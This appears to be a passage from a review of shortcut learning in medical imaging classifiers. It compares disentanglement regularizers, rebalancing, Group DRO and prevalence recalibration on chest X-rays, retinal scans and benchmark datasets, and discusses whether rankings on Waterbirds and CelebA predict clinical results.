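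Their networks, a ResNet-18 for the medical images and a smaller one for the digits, reduced each picture to four numbers. Two of them, z₁, predicted the disease, and the other two, z₂, predicted the shortcut. Training minimized

$$\tfrac12\left(L_1+L_2\right)+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the two predictions, D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets how much that matters. Müller and Berens tried three versions of D. Distance correlation (dCor) checks whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. MINE trains a second network to estimate how much information the parts share. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions of the two parts.

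They also tested adversarial training, which penalises features from which a second classifier can predict the shortcut, and rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare groups. Each cell gives the AUROC on the original, balanced and inverted test sets, in that order:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.74 |
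| Rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.92 |
| dCor | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.88 |
| dCor + rebalancing | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.98 |
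| MINE | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with distance correlation works best. On the inverted chest X-rays, though, rebalancing alone gave 0.38 of the 0.39 improvement. The gap is larger on the retinal scans, where the combination scored 0.98 and rebalancing alone scored 0.90, but the rebalancing score varied by about 0.09 across five training runs.

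MMD may have done poorly because it measures the wrong thing. It is zero when z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if they are identical copies of each other. Müller and Berens suggest instead that it did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

The methods also differed in ways that AUROC doesn't measure. On the chest X-rays, a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the disease features with 85% accuracy after ERM, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. These differences had almost no effect on the diagnosis.

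The size of the gains depended on the strength of the correlation. On the digits, no method helped much until the shortcut matched the label more than 85% of the time, and on the retinal scans the gains began at about 90%. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The improvement from 0.79 to 0.88 on the original chest X-rays doesn't show how much rebalancing would help a network trained on the whole collection, because Müller and Berens created the strong correlation by discarding training images.

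All of these gains depend on knowing the shortcut, since every method uses a shortcut label for each training image. Even the ERM baseline does, because it also learns to predict the shortcut. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a network may switch to another cue, as some did on UrbanCars. The test images come from the same collections as the training images, so the inverted test measures performance when one known correlation reverses, not at a new hospital.

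### Results across hospitals

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applied a regularized version of Group DRO to CT scans from several centres. The method's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.835, compared with 0.804 for ordinary training with class weights. A different regularization setting lowered the score to 0.726, so the setting mattered more than the method. Group DRO also kept failing at one centre, possibly because, according to the paper, its scanner or imaging protocol was unlike any at the other training sites.

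A more successful approach gave the network information about the disease itself. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* tested several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays from one centre, 760 of which showed a pneumothorax. Established algorithms trained only on public data reached an AUROC of at most 0.778, and in some subgroups drains and other tubes left them unable to identify the condition at all. The team's final algorithm trained on fewer images, but some had the detached edge of the lung marked. It reached 0.877 and was less affected by tubes. The team also changed the network design and the sources of training data, so the markings may not account for the whole improvement.

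An external test can still miss a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that a pneumothorax detector might rely on chest drains and generalize well, yet fail in an emergency department, where patients haven't been treated. DeGrave and colleagues note that if COVID-19 is more common in one sex everywhere, a network that can recognise sex from an X-ray may do better than chance at a new hospital without detecting any disease.

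### When a shortcut carries real information

The link between chest drains and pneumothorax holds at most hospitals, so it may not count as spurious under the definition used so far. Age and sex can also affect how likely a disease is, and doctors take them into account. Scanner type is informative too if only the sickest patients get portable X-rays. Whether a model should use such a cue depends on which patients the model is for and what their doctors already know.

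Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, treat the problem as one of calibration. If 75% of the training patients with drains have a pneumothorax and 25% of those without drains do, a network learns to start from a higher probability when it sees a drain. Their proposal is to adjust the scores as if the disease were equally common in both groups. If π_g is the disease rate in group g and the common rate is 50%, the adjusted score r′ satisfies

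$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}$$

With these rates, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.50, and a score of 0.60 for a patient without one becomes 0.82, so the second patient now ranks above the first.

On CheXpert, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.995 when the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis and 0.23 when it didn't. After Kina and Petersen recalibrated the network's scores separately for each group, both figures were 0.73. Their harmonic mean rose from 0.37 to 0.73, compared with 0.56 for DFR. The network had therefore learned something about the disease as well as the drain. But the adjustment requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen used only images that a drain detector classified with high confidence, which may have made this shortcut unusually easy to learn.

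These figures suggest that, in data with the same proportions as the training set, ignoring the drain would lower overall AUROC by roughly 0.12. If each diseased patient is paired with each healthy one, only the diseased patient would have a drain in about 56% of pairs, and only the healthy patient in about 6%. In the remaining pairs, both patients have a drain or neither does, so recalibration doesn't change their order. A hospital that judged the model on all its patients would see a decline, even though the model had become much better at finding untreated cases.

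### Do benchmark rankings predict clinical results?

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Waterbirds, CelebA and clinical data. Its CheXpert groups combine diagnosis with race and gender. The paper's own method, MARLA, corrects a trained network's outputs along the feature directions where errors are concentrated. These are some of the paper's worst-group accuracies when no method had group labels.

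| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% |
| LISA | 77.5% | 57.8% | 37.4% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 75.3% |

Across the 11 methods with comparable scores on all three datasets, the correlation with CheXpert is 0.55 for Waterbirds (95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 0.9) and 0.70 for CelebA (0.2 to 0.9). The agreement is better than the earlier comparisons between Waterbirds and CelebA might suggest, but it may have little to do with shortcuts. CheXpert's K is close to that of Waterbirds, but most of its difficulty seems to come from class imbalance. CRT, which balances the classes, improved on ERM by 33 points on CheXpert. CelebA also has a rare label, so methods that handle rare labels well would tend to score well on both CelebA and CheXpert.

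The agreement didn't extend to hospital records. CVaR DRO beat ERM by about 6 points on Waterbirds, but scored 38.3% to ERM's 72.1% on MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records. Those records are tables, not images, so this result is weaker evidence about medical imaging.

Labeling only some of the relevant groups can also hurt performance. When Gourabathina and colleagues gave DFR labels for race but not gender, its worst-group accuracy on CheXpert was 63.9%, compared with 75.8% with no group labels, though the lower score varied by 10.6 points across three runs.

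None of these comparisons directly tests whether a ranking on Waterbirds or CelebA predicts performance at a new hospital. Gourabathina and colleagues didn't test at a hospital left out of training, and Müller and Berens didn't include Waterbirds or CelebA. A direct test would involve training the same methods on both benchmarks and on X-rays from one group of hospitals, then comparing the benchmark rankings with results at other hospitals, measured separately for treated and untreated patients.
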